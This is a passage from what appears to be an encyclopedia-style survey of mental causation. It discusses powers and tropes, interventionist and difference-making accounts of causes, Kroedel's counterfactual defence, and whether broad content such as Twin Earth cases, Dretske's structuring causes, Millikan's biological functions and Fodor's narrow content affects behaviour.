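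So both versions of the question assume something that Heil denies, either that tropes have further features or that they get their powers from laws. I don't think this settles everything, because a similar question can be asked in Heil's own terms. Someone might say that the meaning of the soprano's note just is its pitch and loudness, a single trope that belongs to an acoustic type and a semantic type, and conclude that the meaning broke the glass. Heil can explain the mistake. The acoustic trope isn't enough to make it true that the note means anything, since the same sound could be nonsense in another language. But this explanation shows that before we credit the woman's belief with what a neural trope causes, we need to know that the trope makes it true that she has the belief.

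Robb deliberately leaves open what makes a trope mental. He invites functionalists to say that it is the trope's causal profile, and others to say that it is how the trope feels or what it represents. The choice matters more than he suggests. If a trope counts as a belief about water partly because of the woman's past dealings with water, then no trope inside her head is enough by itself to make that description true, and her belief starts to look like the soprano's note. If a trope counts as a belief about water because it has the power to make thirsty people reach, then the mental description is true because of the same power that moved her arm. Heil needs this second answer, but it makes the connection between the belief and the reach look suspiciously close.

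### Whether "pain causes wincing" is empty

Functionalists also face the earlier worry about the property of being in a state that causes reaching. If being in pain just is being in a state that causes wincing, then "pain causes wincing" seems as empty as the student doctor's claim in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power.

Ned Block raised this difficulty in 1990, and Robert Rupert critically surveyed the replies in 2006. It is separate from exclusion, since it would remain even if mental properties had no physical rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a functional property to a node in a network, with nothing to it except its connections to other nodes. One version of the argument relies on Hume's doctrine that distinct things have no necessary connections. Another relies on the premise that causes must fall under empirical laws,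 whereas "pain causes wincing" is true by definition. Both versions may also apply to fragility and every other disposition.

Part of the answer is that pain is more than a tendency to wince. A prisoner in agony may keep his face still to deny his captors any satisfaction. Pain makes people wince only in combination with other states, and we need experience to find out which. But if we add all those states to the definition of pain, the full statement of what pain does will be as empty as the short one.

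The identity theory helps more, because it lets us redescribe the cause. If Jones's pain is the firing of his C-fibres, we can say that the firing made him wince, which nobody could have learned from a definition. Early functionalists such as David Lewis and Armstrong identified mental states with their realizers in this way. Yet Heil and Robb think that properties are powers, so it seems that the firing must also be a power to produce certain effects, and the same worry then applies to it.

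Here they reject Hume's doctrine. Robb gives the example of two meshed gears of the same size. When one turns clockwise, their shapes and rigidity mean that the other must turn anticlockwise at the same speed. The connection is necessary, but the first gear still causes the second to turn. On this view, causes fit their effects as the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle fit together. We may have to examine the pieces to discover the fit, so a statement about what a power does can be necessary and still tell us something new. Heil adds that every power is also a quality. A property is therefore never just a node, because it always has a character of its own as well as something it can do.

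This answers the charge of emptiness, but it conflicts with something many philosophers find obvious, that the same properties could have had different effects if the laws had been different. Heil and Robb have to say that Zhang's light-reflecting black would be some property other than black. Robb acknowledges that a defender of his view must confront Humean doubts, although he doesn't try to answer them in the 2015 paper. The answer also doesn't save the functional property that the woman and the Martian were supposed to share, since Heil denies that there is one.

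If each quality is identical to a power, as Heil claims, then experiences that differ in quality must also differ in what they can do. Kim thought that Alice's experience of tomatoes could differ in quality from Bob's while doing exactly the same things, so he left felt qualities out of his reduction. Heil can say that the look of a tomato has effects that Kim couldn't give it, but only by denying this possibility, which many people find easy to imagine.

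## Difference-making: mental states as the variables that control behaviour

While the answers in the last two sections depend on what a mental property is, another group of philosophers starts from what causation is. They think of a cause as something you could change to change something else. You could stop the woman reaching for her glass by telling her that it holds bleach. If you instead replaced a few of the neurons that realize her belief with others that realize the same belief, she would still reach for it. On this view, that is a reason to say that her belief caused the movement, and perhaps to deny that the exact state of her neurons did.

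### Interventions

James Woodward developed the best-known version of this view in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. X and Y are variables, so each can take at least two values. For example, X might be whether the woman believes that the glass holds water, and Y whether her arm moves.

An intervention changes a variable from outside the system, but not every such change is a fair test of what that variable causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples of unfair tests. Barometer readings fall before storms because low atmospheric pressure causes both. If an experimenter pushes the dial down only on days when she knows the pressure is low, storms will still follow, although the dial does not cause them. She should set the dial at random. In the other example, patients recover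 after a doctor gives them a drug, but only because of the placebo effect of being treated. The doctor's action affected their recovery by a route that bypassed the drug. An intervention on X must therefore be "surgical", so that if Y changes, it changes only through X.

Telling the woman quietly that the glass holds bleach seems to pass this test, since it stops her arm only by changing what she believes. Screaming it at her might fail, because the noise alone could make her freeze.

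The definition doesn't require that anyone could carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the moon. The definition also doesn't explain causation in noncausal terms, because intervening on something means causing it to change. Woodward accepts this because he wants to clarify what causal claims commit us to and how experiments bear on them, and a nonreductive definition can do that.

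### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, apply a similar idea to properties that are simply present or absent. They say that the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

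We assess each conditional by looking at the possible situations most like the actual one. For the second to be true, G must be absent in all the closest situations in which F is absent.

On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the first condition is trivially true whenever F and G are both actually present, because no other situation is as much like the actual one as the actual one itself. List and Menzies relax this rule by counting situations that differ from the actual one only in unimportant ways as equally close to it. The first condition then requires that G would still have accompanied F if some unimportant details had been different.

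Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150mg. Taking at least 150mg made the difference, because similar patients would recover with that much and stay ill with less. Taking more than 50mg did not, since a similar patient given 100mg would have stayed ill. Nor did taking exactly 150mg, since without it he might have had 200mg and still recovered. This test gives List and Menzies a version of Yablo's requirement that causes be proportional to their effects, without his claim that mental properties are related to neural ones as red is to scarlet.

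### A variable with three values

Let P be a physical variable in the woman's brain that can be 0, 1 or 2. She has mental state M when P is 1 or 2, and lacks it when P is 0. On this occasion P is 1, and she reaches for the glass. The two cases below differ only in what would have happened if P had been 2.

| Value of P | M | Does she reach? (first case) | Does she reach? (second case) |
|---|---|---|---|
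| 0 | Absent | No | No |
| 1 | Present | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Present | Yes | No |

In the first case, M meets both conditions. If M is present, P is 1 or 2, and she reaches either way. If M is absent, P is 0, and she doesn't reach.

"P is 1" meets the first condition, because she reaches whenever P is 1. Whether it meets the second depends on what P would have been if it had not been 1. If the nearest alternative is that P is 2, she would still have reached, so the condition fails. In that case M made the difference, and the physical state that realized it did not, even though that state guaranteed the reach.

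In the second case, only P = 1 produces the action. If P had been 2 or 0, she would not have reached, so "P is 1" meets both conditions. M still meets the second, since she never reaches without it. But if a situation with P = 2 is among the closest in which she has M, M could easily have been present without the reach, so M fails the first condition. In that case, only the physical state is a difference-maker.

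Each verdict depends on how close situations in which P is 2 are to the actual one. In the first case, if P would have been 0 had it not been 1, then "P is 1" meets both conditions, and so does M. In the second case, if situations in which P is 2 are too remote to be among the closest in which M is present, then M meets both conditions, and so does "P is 1". Under either assumption, both properties count as causes.

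The second case has the same structure as the alarm case in Tiehen's objection to Yablo. List and Menzies can say that the woman's belief did set off the alarm, provided that other realizers of the belief were remote possibilities.

### When the exclusion principle holds

List and Menzies distinguish two versions of the exclusion principle. On Kim's, a sufficient physical cause rules out any distinct mental cause. The first case is a counterexample if causes are difference-makers, because "P is 1" is sufficient for the reach and M still causes it. List and Menzies also doubt that sufficiency has much to do with causation. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but it makes no difference. (Kim would answer that he had production in mind, not mere sufficiency or dependence.)

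The other version says that a property and its realizer are never both difference-making causes of the same effect. List and Menzies prove that this is sometimes true and sometimes false. For a mental property M, its neural realizer N and a piece of behaviour B, both M and N are causes of B exactly when these three conditions hold:

1. B is present in all the closest situations in which M is present.
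2. B is absent in all the closest situations in which M is absent.
3. B is absent in any of the closest situations without N in which M is still present.

The first two conditions are met when M makes a difference to B. The third is met when this relation is *realization-sensitive*, meaning that B would have been absent if something else had realized M. So the principle fails when a mental property causes something in a realization-sensitive way.

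When the exclusion principle holds, it can rule out either the mental or the physical cause. In *upwards exclusion*, N makes the difference and M doesn't, as in the second case with P = 2 close by. Kim feared this would always happen. In *downwards exclusion*, M makes the difference and N doesn't, as in the first case with P = 2 close by. Philosophers had mostly overlooked this second possibility.

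List and Menzies think downwards exclusion is normal for mental causes, because we generally expect a cause to keep its effect when the circumstances vary a little. Lewis compared shooting somebody at point-blank range with writing a letter of recommendation. The shot would have killed the victim in almost any similar circumstances. The letter gets one candidate a job, so another takes a job in a distant city, where she meets her husband and has descendants. Without the letter those descendants would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say the letter caused their deaths, because many small changes would have broken the chain. List and Menzies suggest that we likewise expect mental causes to keep their effects when their realizers vary.

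List and Menzies borrow an example from Woodward. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Using the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, while guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate. List and Menzies infer that a monkey's intention caused its reach and that the particular sequence of firing did not, since another sequence would have realized the same intention and led to the same reach.

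This is a good reason to think that the exact sequence was too specific to be the difference-maker. But an average firing rate is also a neural property. If the rate is present exactly when the intention is, it meets every condition for difference-making that the intention meets, and a reductionist can say that the intention is identical to the firing rate. The same is true in the three-valued example, where "P is 1 or 2" is present in exactly the situations in which M is. Downwards exclusion therefore rules out only physical causes that are more detailed than the mental state. This result is weaker than a nonreductive physicalist might have hoped for, but it makes the view easier to reconcile with the completeness of the physical, because the movement can still have a physical difference-maker as well as a sufficient physical condition.

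List and Menzies allow which situations count as close to depend on context and on the conventions of particular sciences. Two scientists could then agree on everything in the table but disagree about whether "P is 1" caused the reach, because only one of them treats P = 2 as a serious alternative. That seems tolerable if causal claims are always relative to a range of alternatives, but it is awkward for anyone who thought there was a single answer to what moved the woman's arm. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two other objections and offers a theory, based on Yablo's earlier work, that he thinks avoids them. He doubts that List and Menzies have shown the exclusion principle to be false for difference-makers.

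List still relies on this notion of a cause. One condition for free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) is that an agent's intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions.

### When "setting the mental state" is ambiguous

So far each value of P has either guaranteed the reach or ruled it out. Suppose instead that when P is 1 the woman reaches 90% of the time, and when P is 2 she reaches 10% of the time. She has M in both cases. If we intervened to give her M, how likely would she be to reach?

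The answer depends on how the intervention gives her M. If it sets P to 1, the probability that she reaches is 90%, and if it sets P to 2, the probability is 10%. A method that produced each value half the time would give 50%. If she reaches half the time when P is 0, then giving her M could raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the method.

Observational studies would have the same problem. If 80% of the people with M in one population have it because P is 1, 74% of those with M would reach. In a population with the proportions reversed, only 26% would. Psychologists studying the two populations might publish conflicting estimates of M's effect, even though the physical processes were the same in both.

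Total cholesterol is a more familiar example. Suppose, as doctors long assumed, that one kind of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another protects against it. Then raising someone's total cholesterol has no definite effect on their heart unless we specify which kind goes up.

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, excludes such cases by requiring that all or almost all the realizers of a cause have the same effect, or give the effect the same probability. The temperature of a gas meets this requirement. An enormous number of arrangements of molecules realize any given temperature, but which of them is present makes almost no difference to the pressure. M doesn't meet the requirement in the 90% and 10% case, so Woodward wouldn't count M as a cause of the reach.

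This may seem too strict. If she never reaches when P is 0, then every way of giving her M makes reaching more likely, and it is odd to deny that M has any influence. But the claim that M causes the reach would still be a poor guide to what will happen if we bring M about. It seems better to treat M's causal role as a matter of degree. If the two probabilities were 90% and 88%, M would be nearly as useful for prediction and control as temperature. If they are 90% and 10%, psychologists should look for a variable that distinguishes the two realizers.

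Whether beliefs and desires meet the requirement is therefore an empirical matter. We can usually change what people do by changing what they believe, without knowing anything about their neurons, and this is some evidence that many beliefs and desires meet it. It isn't evidence about every mental state that has an ordinary name, since "anger", for instance, might cover several brain states with quite different effects.

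### Baumgartner's objection

Shapiro and Sober, Menzies, Raatikainen, and others have argued that interventionism protects nonreductive physicalism from exclusion arguments. Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that Woodward's original theory implies the opposite.

An intervention on the woman's mental state must affect her reaching, if at all, only through that state. But her mental state supervenes on its physical base, so it can't change unless the base changes too. The base is a distinct variable that also affects whether she reaches, so any attempt to change her mental state also changes a second cause of the reach. Similarly, giving patients a drug also gives them the reassurance of being treated. A doctor can hold that reassurance fixed by using a dummy pill, but nobody can hold the physical base fixed while changing the mental state.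 So there are no interventions on the mental state with respect to the reach, and by Woodward's definition the mental state doesn't cause it.

Baumgartner points out that this argument needs fewer premises than Kim's. It doesn't rely on a ban on overdetermination. Given that the mental state supervenes on a distinct physical base that causes the reach, the conclusion follows from the definition of an intervention.

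Woodward replied by revising the definition. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) argues that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed when we test a causal claim. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) says that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously makes a matching change to its realizer. The realizer isn't a confounder in the way atmospheric pressure is when we ask whether barometers cause storms. On this definition, telling the woman about the bleach counts as an intervention on her belief even though it also changes her neurons.

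Woodward's exception has a good rationale that has nothing to do with minds, although we may suspect that he made it only to rescue mental causes. We hold a factor fixed to find out whether the effect is due to that factor instead of the one we are studying. This makes sense only if the one we are studying can change while the other stays the same. A barometer reading can change while the atmospheric pressure stays the same, but a gas's temperature can't change while every molecule's motion stays the same. If we had to hold the molecular motions fixed, we would have to apply the same rule to every supervening variable. None could pass, so the test couldn't tell us which of them matter. Chemists would also be wrong to say that heating a sealed flask raises the pressure inside it.

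Even so, the revision doesn't show that mental properties cause anything themselves. Suppose that a mental property supervenes on the woman's brain state but is causally idle, as Kim thinks it must be if it is distinct from its physical base. Manipulating the property would still change the base, and the base would still change what she does, so the revised test would count the property as a cause. No experiment that meets Woodward's definition could therefore distinguish an efficacious mental property from an idle one with the same base. Baumgartner concludes that the weakened theory either doesn't apply to supervening causes or makes claims about them meaningless. "Meaningless" seems too strong, since the claim that her belief causes her reach still implies a good deal about what would happen if we changed her mind. But it doesn't rule out that the belief is idle, which was Kim's worry.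 *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* reports that Woodward doesn't think Kim's argument can be stated coherently in interventionist terms. That gives interventionists a reason to ignore the argument, but someone who already accepts Kim's notion of production may take it as a sign that interventionism leaves something out.

A related challenge comes from causal Bayesian networks, the diagrams of variables and arrows that statisticians use to represent causes. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Gebharter's argument that the theory of these networks vindicates Kim. The argument is serious for interventionists because they rely on the same theory. Its appeal is easy to see in the three-valued example. Once we know the value of P, learning whether the woman has M tells us nothing more about whether she will reach, so an arrow from M to the reach looks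 redundant.

In the first case, though, the redundancy runs in both directions, because once we know that she has M, we also learn nothing more by finding out whether P is 1 or 2. Woodward calls this *conditional independence* and thinks it allows scientists to explain things at one level while ignoring the details below. It fails in the 90% and 10% case, where knowing P adds information that M leaves out. This gives us a useful distinction between good and bad mental variables, which Gebharter's argument, if sound, would erase.

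### Whether dualists can use the same argument

Woodward's revision works only if the woman's mental state can't vary while everything physical stays the same. Dualists think it could, at least in principle, so the revision seems not to help them. In *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, Kroedel (2019) tries to defend mental causation for both physicalists and dualists with the simpler principle that one event causes a later event if the later one would not have occurred without it.

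Physicalists can argue from the premise that, necessarily, the woman has her belief if and only if her brain has one of the properties that can realize it. If her brain had lacked all of these properties, her arm would not have moved. So if she had not had the belief, her arm would not have moved, and therefore the belief caused the movement.

Kroedel's principle requires only the second of List and Menzies's conditions, so it counts more things as causes. In the case where only P = 1 produces the action, M counts as a cause however close P = 2 is, since without M she would not have reached. This isn't clearly an advantage. Suppose a man holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and is electrocuted. Aluminium conducts electricity and is also opaque. If the ladder had not been opaque, it would presumably have been made of glass or clear plastic and he would have survived, so Kroedel's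 principle counts the ladder's opacity as a cause of his death.

Kroedel considers several ways to avoid this result and decides to accept it. He says that the opacity is a cause, but has so little explanatory relevance that we don't normally mention it, whereas mental causes are obviously relevant to explaining what people do. This is consistent, but it means that on the principle alone, the woman's belief has no better standing than the opacity of the ladder. Interventionists can do better. Transparent conductors exist, so we can make the ladder transparent while holding its conductivity fixed, and the man still dies. Woodward's revision allows this test because the opacity and the conductivity can vary separately.

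The dualist version is harder. Kroedel's dualist believes that laws of nature connect brain states with mental states, but that these laws could have been different. We now have to ask what would have happened if the woman had not had her belief, and there are two ways to imagine its absence:

- A small violation of physical law gives her a different brain state, one that doesn't go with the belief. Her arm then stays still.
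- A small violation of a psychophysical law removes the belief and leaves her brain exactly as it was. Her arm then moves as before.

On Lewis's usual criteria for closeness, the second possibility is closer to what actually happened. Both possibilities involve one small violation of law, but in the second the rest of physical history stays the same. So if she had not had the belief, she would have reached anyway. Kroedel's principle therefore gives no reason to call the belief a cause.

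Kroedel replies that a dualist can hold that any situation violating the psychophysical laws is further from the actual one than any situation violating only ordinary laws, such as those of physics. He calls this view *super-nomological dualism*. On this view, the first possibility is closer and her arm stays still, so the movement depends on the belief.

An obvious objection is that this assumption is ad hoc. Kroedel answers that dualists already think the mind is special, and that it may be easier to imagine electricity without magnetism than one's body without one's mind. He adds that even without independent support, the assumption may be worth making to save mental causation, just as astrophysicists posit dark matter to save their theory of gravity.

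Neither answer is very persuasive. Many dualists hold their view largely because they find zombies easy to imagine. They can say that zombies are possible but remote, though they then can't claim that bodies without minds are especially hard to imagine. Astrophysicists can look for dark matter in other ways, such as by measuring how much it bends light from distant galaxies. But it is hard to think of any observation that would show whether the laws connecting brains with minds are more secure than the laws of physics.

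Even if we grant the special laws, a further difficulty remains, because epiphenomenalists could accept them too. They could then agree with Kroedel that if a burn had not hurt, the hand would not have moved, because the brain event that caused both the pain and the movement would not have happened. They would still deny that the pain caused the movement. So Kroedel's dualist and the epiphenomenalist can agree about every counterfactual in the argument and disagree only about whether that kind of dependence is enough for causation.

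## Whether content that depends on the outside world can affect behaviour

So far, the alternative to the woman's belief as a cause of her behaviour has been a state of her own brain. But if her belief has broad content, the state of her brain doesn't determine what she believes, which may depend partly on rivers she has never seen or on events in her childhood.

### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for broad content comes from Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. It looks like water, tastes like water and quenches thirst. Suppose the woman has a twin there who is like her in every intrinsic respect. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the twins couldn't be exact duplicates, but we could tell the same story about a metal that bodies don't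 contain.) Neither twin knows any chemistry.

When the woman says "there is water in the glass", she is talking about H₂O, because that is the liquid she and the people around her have dealt with all their lives. Her twin makes the same sounds but is talking about XYZ. If somebody secretly filled both glasses with H₂O, the woman would be right and her twin would be wrong.

Putnam was writing about the meanings of words, but philosophers soon extended his conclusion to thoughts. If one twin's belief could be true while the other's was false, they don't believe the same thing. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what people think also depends on how others in their community use words. Externalism about content is the view that what someone thinks depends partly on things outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares thoughts to mosquito bites.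 A surgeon could make a mark just like a mosquito bite, but it wouldn't be one because no mosquito made it. An internalist can still agree that the environment affects us. Radiation can cause cancer, for example, but having cancer is an internal state.

### The coin and the vending machine

The twins reach for their glasses at the same speed and angle, although one has a belief about water and the other about XYZ. Their beliefs differ in content but their movements are the same, so content seems to have no effect on behaviour. Likewise, the surgeon's mark might itch exactly as much as a real bite.

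Dretske illustrated the threat with a vending machine. A coin is a quarter partly because a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds only to intrinsic features such as its shape, so a good counterfeit would work equally well. The people who build these machines rely on objects with those features nearly always being quarters. If our brains work the same way, evolution and learning may have connected a certain brain state to our muscles because people in that state are nearly always near water, but the muscles respond only to the brain state.

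Brendan Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997) reports a similar argument from Colin McGinn that the systems that move our bodies don't need any way of responding to the distant things we think about. Tim Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* (1992) describes the same puzzle about a thought of Chicago. Crane says it would seem to take magic for a relation to Chicago to be directly responsible for what he does in London.

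Some answers to Kim's problem don't help with this one. Karen Bennett could say that the belief and its neural realizer don't overdetermine the reach, because the realizer couldn't occur in those circumstances without the belief. But the twin has the same neural state without the belief about water, and she still reaches. To use Bennett's answer, we would have to count part of the environment as part of the belief's realizer. The subset account has a similar difficulty, because a brain state's powers don't determine whether it is about H₂O or XYZ.

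The problem would remain even if Twin Earth were impossible. Preti (1998), in *The Irrelevance of Supervenience*, argues that a concept's content could consist in a relation to the world even if people with identical brains had to have the same concepts. If H₂O were the only liquid that could produce the woman's brain state, her muscles would still respond to nerve signals, not to her relation to H₂O.

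### What would have happened without the intention

Heil and Mele addressed the threat from broad content in "Mental Causes" (1991). The following year Mele took it up again in *Springs of Action*, whose second chapter, as the book's table of contents shows, is called "Mental Causation". Like Davidson, he defends a causal theory of action, which counts an agent's reasons among the causes of what she does. A critic could object that brain states do the causal work and could have realized different reasons if the agent had had a different history. A review of *Springs of Action* in *The Thomist* (1995) summarises Mele's answer and uses the example of ordering a glass of the house chardonnay. If the person ordering is Alice, we can set out the chapter's argument as follows:

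1. A physical process in Alice's brain produces the movements she makes in ordering the wine.
2. That process realizes her reasons for ordering it only because it has an appropriate causal history.
3. Her behaviour is the intentional action of ordering wine because it results, in the right way, from a process that realizes those reasons.
4. So if she had not intended to order wine, she would not have acted as she did.
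5. So what she desires, believes and intends makes a systematic difference to what she does.

The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. If Alice's desire for wine made her so nervous that she blurted out "chardonnay", she wouldn't have ordered it intentionally, even though her desire caused her to say the word.

Externalists can accept the argument's claim that Alice's history helps determine what she intends, and physicalists can accept its claim that physical processes produce her movements. But the fourth step could mean either that she would not have performed the same action or that she would not have made the same movements.

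If the counterfactual is about movements, the Twin Earth case doesn't refute it. In the closest situations in which Alice doesn't intend to order wine, her brain is in a different state, so her mouth moves differently, and she orders beer or says nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person's intrinsic properties don't guarantee the contents of her beliefs, but that in her actual environment the two go together so reliably that the counterfactual is true. The encyclopedia cites Mele's chapter as a discussion of such counterfactuals.

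But the coin passes this test too. If Gus had not inserted a quarter, he would probably have inserted a dime or nothing, and he wouldn't have got his snack. So the coin's being a quarter makes a difference to what the machine does in the same sense that Alice's intention makes a difference to her movements. If we accept this result, Dretske's example no longer shows that being a quarter is irrelevant. Anyone who finds the example convincing must require something more than this counterfactual. Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, argues that a counterfactual test doesn't capture the causal relevance we ascribe to mental features.

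If the fourth step is about actions, it holds even on Twin Earth. A duplicate of Alice who had no connection with wine might make the same sounds, but she wouldn't be ordering wine. Similarly, Gus pays for his snack if he inserts a quarter and cheats if he inserts a slug. The coin's origin matters to whether he paid, but it doesn't help make the snack fall. This is a good answer to the doubt that a causal theory of *action* can give reasons a role if their contents are broad, but it doesn't explain how the content of a thought can affect the movement of a body.

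### Learning and structuring causes

Dretske tried to give content a more substantial role by changing what it is supposed to explain. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he distinguishes triggering causes, which are regularly followed by their effects, from structuring causes, which make a triggering cause produce the effect it does. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

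Dretske also thinks that behaviour is a process that includes its internal cause. The woman's behaviour is her belief and desire *causing* her arm to move, not the movement itself. To explain her behaviour, we have to explain why those states cause that movement, so we need a structuring cause.

To see how content could be a cause of behaviour, imagine a young jay in a region where the only butterflies with orange and black wings are poisonous.

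1. A state of the jay's visual system, O, is active when one of these butterflies is in view and hardly ever otherwise. In Dretske's terms, O *indicates* the poisonous butterflies. It doesn't yet affect whether the jay turns away.
2. The jay eats several of the butterflies and is sick each time. This strengthens the connection between O and the muscles that turn the jay away.
3. A month later, the jay sees another one. Light from its wings activates O, and O makes the jay turn away.

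The light and the activation of O are triggering causes of the turning movement. What O indicated is a structuring cause, because O came to control the movement through learning as a result of indicating something the jay needed to avoid. O now has the function of indicating poisonous butterflies. If a harmless butterfly with the same wings arrives from another region, the jay will misrepresent it as poisonous and turn away.

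There is something similar in the history of the vending machine. Its designers made it respond to objects of a certain shape because those objects were quarters. But the designers understood what quarters are and made use of that fact. The jay has no designer who knows what O indicates, so O's indicating it has to make a difference through the jay's own experience. (Training a neural network raises a similar question about what its internal states indicate.)

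One objection is that learning responds only to what happens inside the jay. The connection grew stronger because O was active shortly before the jay was sick. If a scientist had activated O with an electrode at the same moments, with no butterflies around, the same connection would have formed. The jay's learning mechanism then seems to be another vending machine, because it responds to the timing of brain events but not to what they indicate.

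The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dretske could appeal to counterfactual dependence. If O had not indicated poisonous butterflies, it would not have been active at the right times, and the jay would not have learned to turn away. The electrode case doesn't refute this claim, just as the fact that lightning could have started a fire doesn't show that a match didn't. But the account then needs a counterfactual theory of causal relevance, and on such a theory content may already be relevant without Dretske's account.

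The reply is also less convincing when learning is fast. If the jay learned from a single meal, it wouldn't have mattered whether O reliably indicated poison or just happened to be active once before the jay got sick. O's reliability matters more when an animal has to try something repeatedly and keeps doing it only if it usually works.

Others object that what O indicated in the past isn't relevant to what the jay does now. By the time the jay sees the new butterfly, the connection between O and the jay's muscles already exists. If every poisonous butterfly had died the day before, leaving only harmless ones with the same wings, the jay would still turn away. But when we say that the woman reached because she thought there was water in the glass, we seem to mean that what she thought mattered when she reached, not only during her childhood.

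Dretske's account of behaviour gives him an answer. The process in which O causes the jay to turn happens now, and an explanation of a present process can cite whatever set it up. For example, work a programmer finished years ago helps explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor today. This seems right about explanation, but it gives content a smaller role than many people wanted. Dretske also needs to say more about new beliefs. The woman may never have seen this glass before, so no earlier learning could have recruited the belief that it holds water. He could appeal to how she acquired her concepts of water and of glasses, but he would then need to explain how they combine to control a movement that neither controlled alone.

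It is also unclear which of the facts indicated by O structured the connection. O indicates both orange and black wings and poisonous butterflies, and the jay's learning would have gone the same way whichever we took to be O's content. If the jay has a belief about butterflies and not just about wings, its learning history doesn't seem to show that this content was responsible for the connection.

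Still, the notion of a structuring cause shows how something outside an animal can matter to what its internal states do without acting on its muscles. In the abstract of a 2002 paper, Wim de Muijnck uses the notion to defend relational properties in general. He argues that their critics confuse causal efficacy, a dependence between events or states of affairs, with causal influence, an interaction between objects. If efficacy is only dependence, the distance between the woman and the rivers is no obstacle, though Kim would deny that dependence is enough.

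### Biological function

Ruth Millikan also explains content by history, but she begins with evolution. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. A heart that is too diseased to pump still has this function. Millikan thinks representations have functions in the same sense. For example, a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. The mechanisms that produce and respond to these dances evolved because the dances often corresponded to where nectar was. So the dance represents the location of nectar, even if someone has just cut down the flowers.

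On this view, psychology is a branch of biology, as the title of Millikan's essay in Heil and Mele's volume, "Explanation in Biopsychology", suggests. To explain why bees find nectar, a biologist describes their muscles and also the correspondence between their dances and the location of the flowers, since that correspondence is why flying in the direction indicated by the dance usually works. Broad content similarly helps explain why human behaviour succeeds. The woman's brain state explains why her arm moves, but an explanation of why she gets a drink must also mention that her belief about the glass is true.

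Dretske didn't think natural selection could replace learning. Selection can explain why there are jays with a certain innate connection in their brains, rather than jays without it. But he thought this didn't explain why a particular jay has the connection, and that a reason has to explain what the individual does.

Both theories have trouble with creatures that have no past. Artiga (2012) discusses the "Swampman" objection to historical theories such as Millikan's. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so historical theories imply that he has no beliefs, even though he would walk out of the swamp and ask for a drink.

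Jesse Prinz tried to solve this problem by appealing to counterfactuals instead. As Artiga explains, Prinz thinks that John's concept is about dogs partly because, in nearby possible situations in which John has the concept, dogs cause him to use it. Swampman could meet such a condition. Others accept that Swampman has no thoughts and say that this surprises us because we forget how unlike us he is. But even if they are right, he moves exactly as a thinking man would, so a historical theory of content still faces the original threat that content makes no difference to how we move.

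### Narrow content

If broad content doesn't affect movement, perhaps the twins share another kind of content that does. Both expect a clear liquid that will quench their thirst, and this seems to be why both reach for it.

Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument for this view in "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991). He agreed that relational properties can affect what something can do. Being a planet, for example, is a relational property that affects a body's path and therefore what it can collide with. But suppose we call every particle in the universe an "H-particle" when Fodor's dime is heads up and a "T-particle" when it is tails up. Turning the dime over changes a relational property of every particle but doesn't give any of them new powers.

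Fodor wanted to know whether the difference between the twins' beliefs is more like being a planet or like being an H-particle. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The woman's belief leads her to try to get water, and her twin's leads her to try to get XYZ.
2. When two causes differ and their effects differ, the difference between the causes is a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference between the effects isn't a conceptual truth.
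3. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to attempts to get water, where thoughts about XYZ would lead to attempts to get XYZ.
4. So the difference between the twins' beliefs isn't a difference in causal power.
5. Psychology should classify mental states by their causal powers.
6. So psychology needs a kind of content that the twins share.

Being a planet counts as a causal power under the second premise, because we can't work out from the definition of "planet" how a body will move. But if a difference in the twins' behaviour follows from how we describe it, that difference doesn't seem to be evidence of a further power.

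Critics have attacked several steps in Fodor's argument for individualism. In the abstract on PhilArchive, Anthony Dardis (2002) agrees that thoughts about water and about XYZ don't have different causal powers with respect to intentional properties of behaviour, but denies that the argument succeeds. Egan, in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991), argues that a metaphysical argument can't establish that every scientific psychology must ignore a thinker's surroundings. One might also doubt the fifth premise, since biologists classify hearts by what they are for, not only by what they can do, so a diseased heart that can't pump still counts as a heart.

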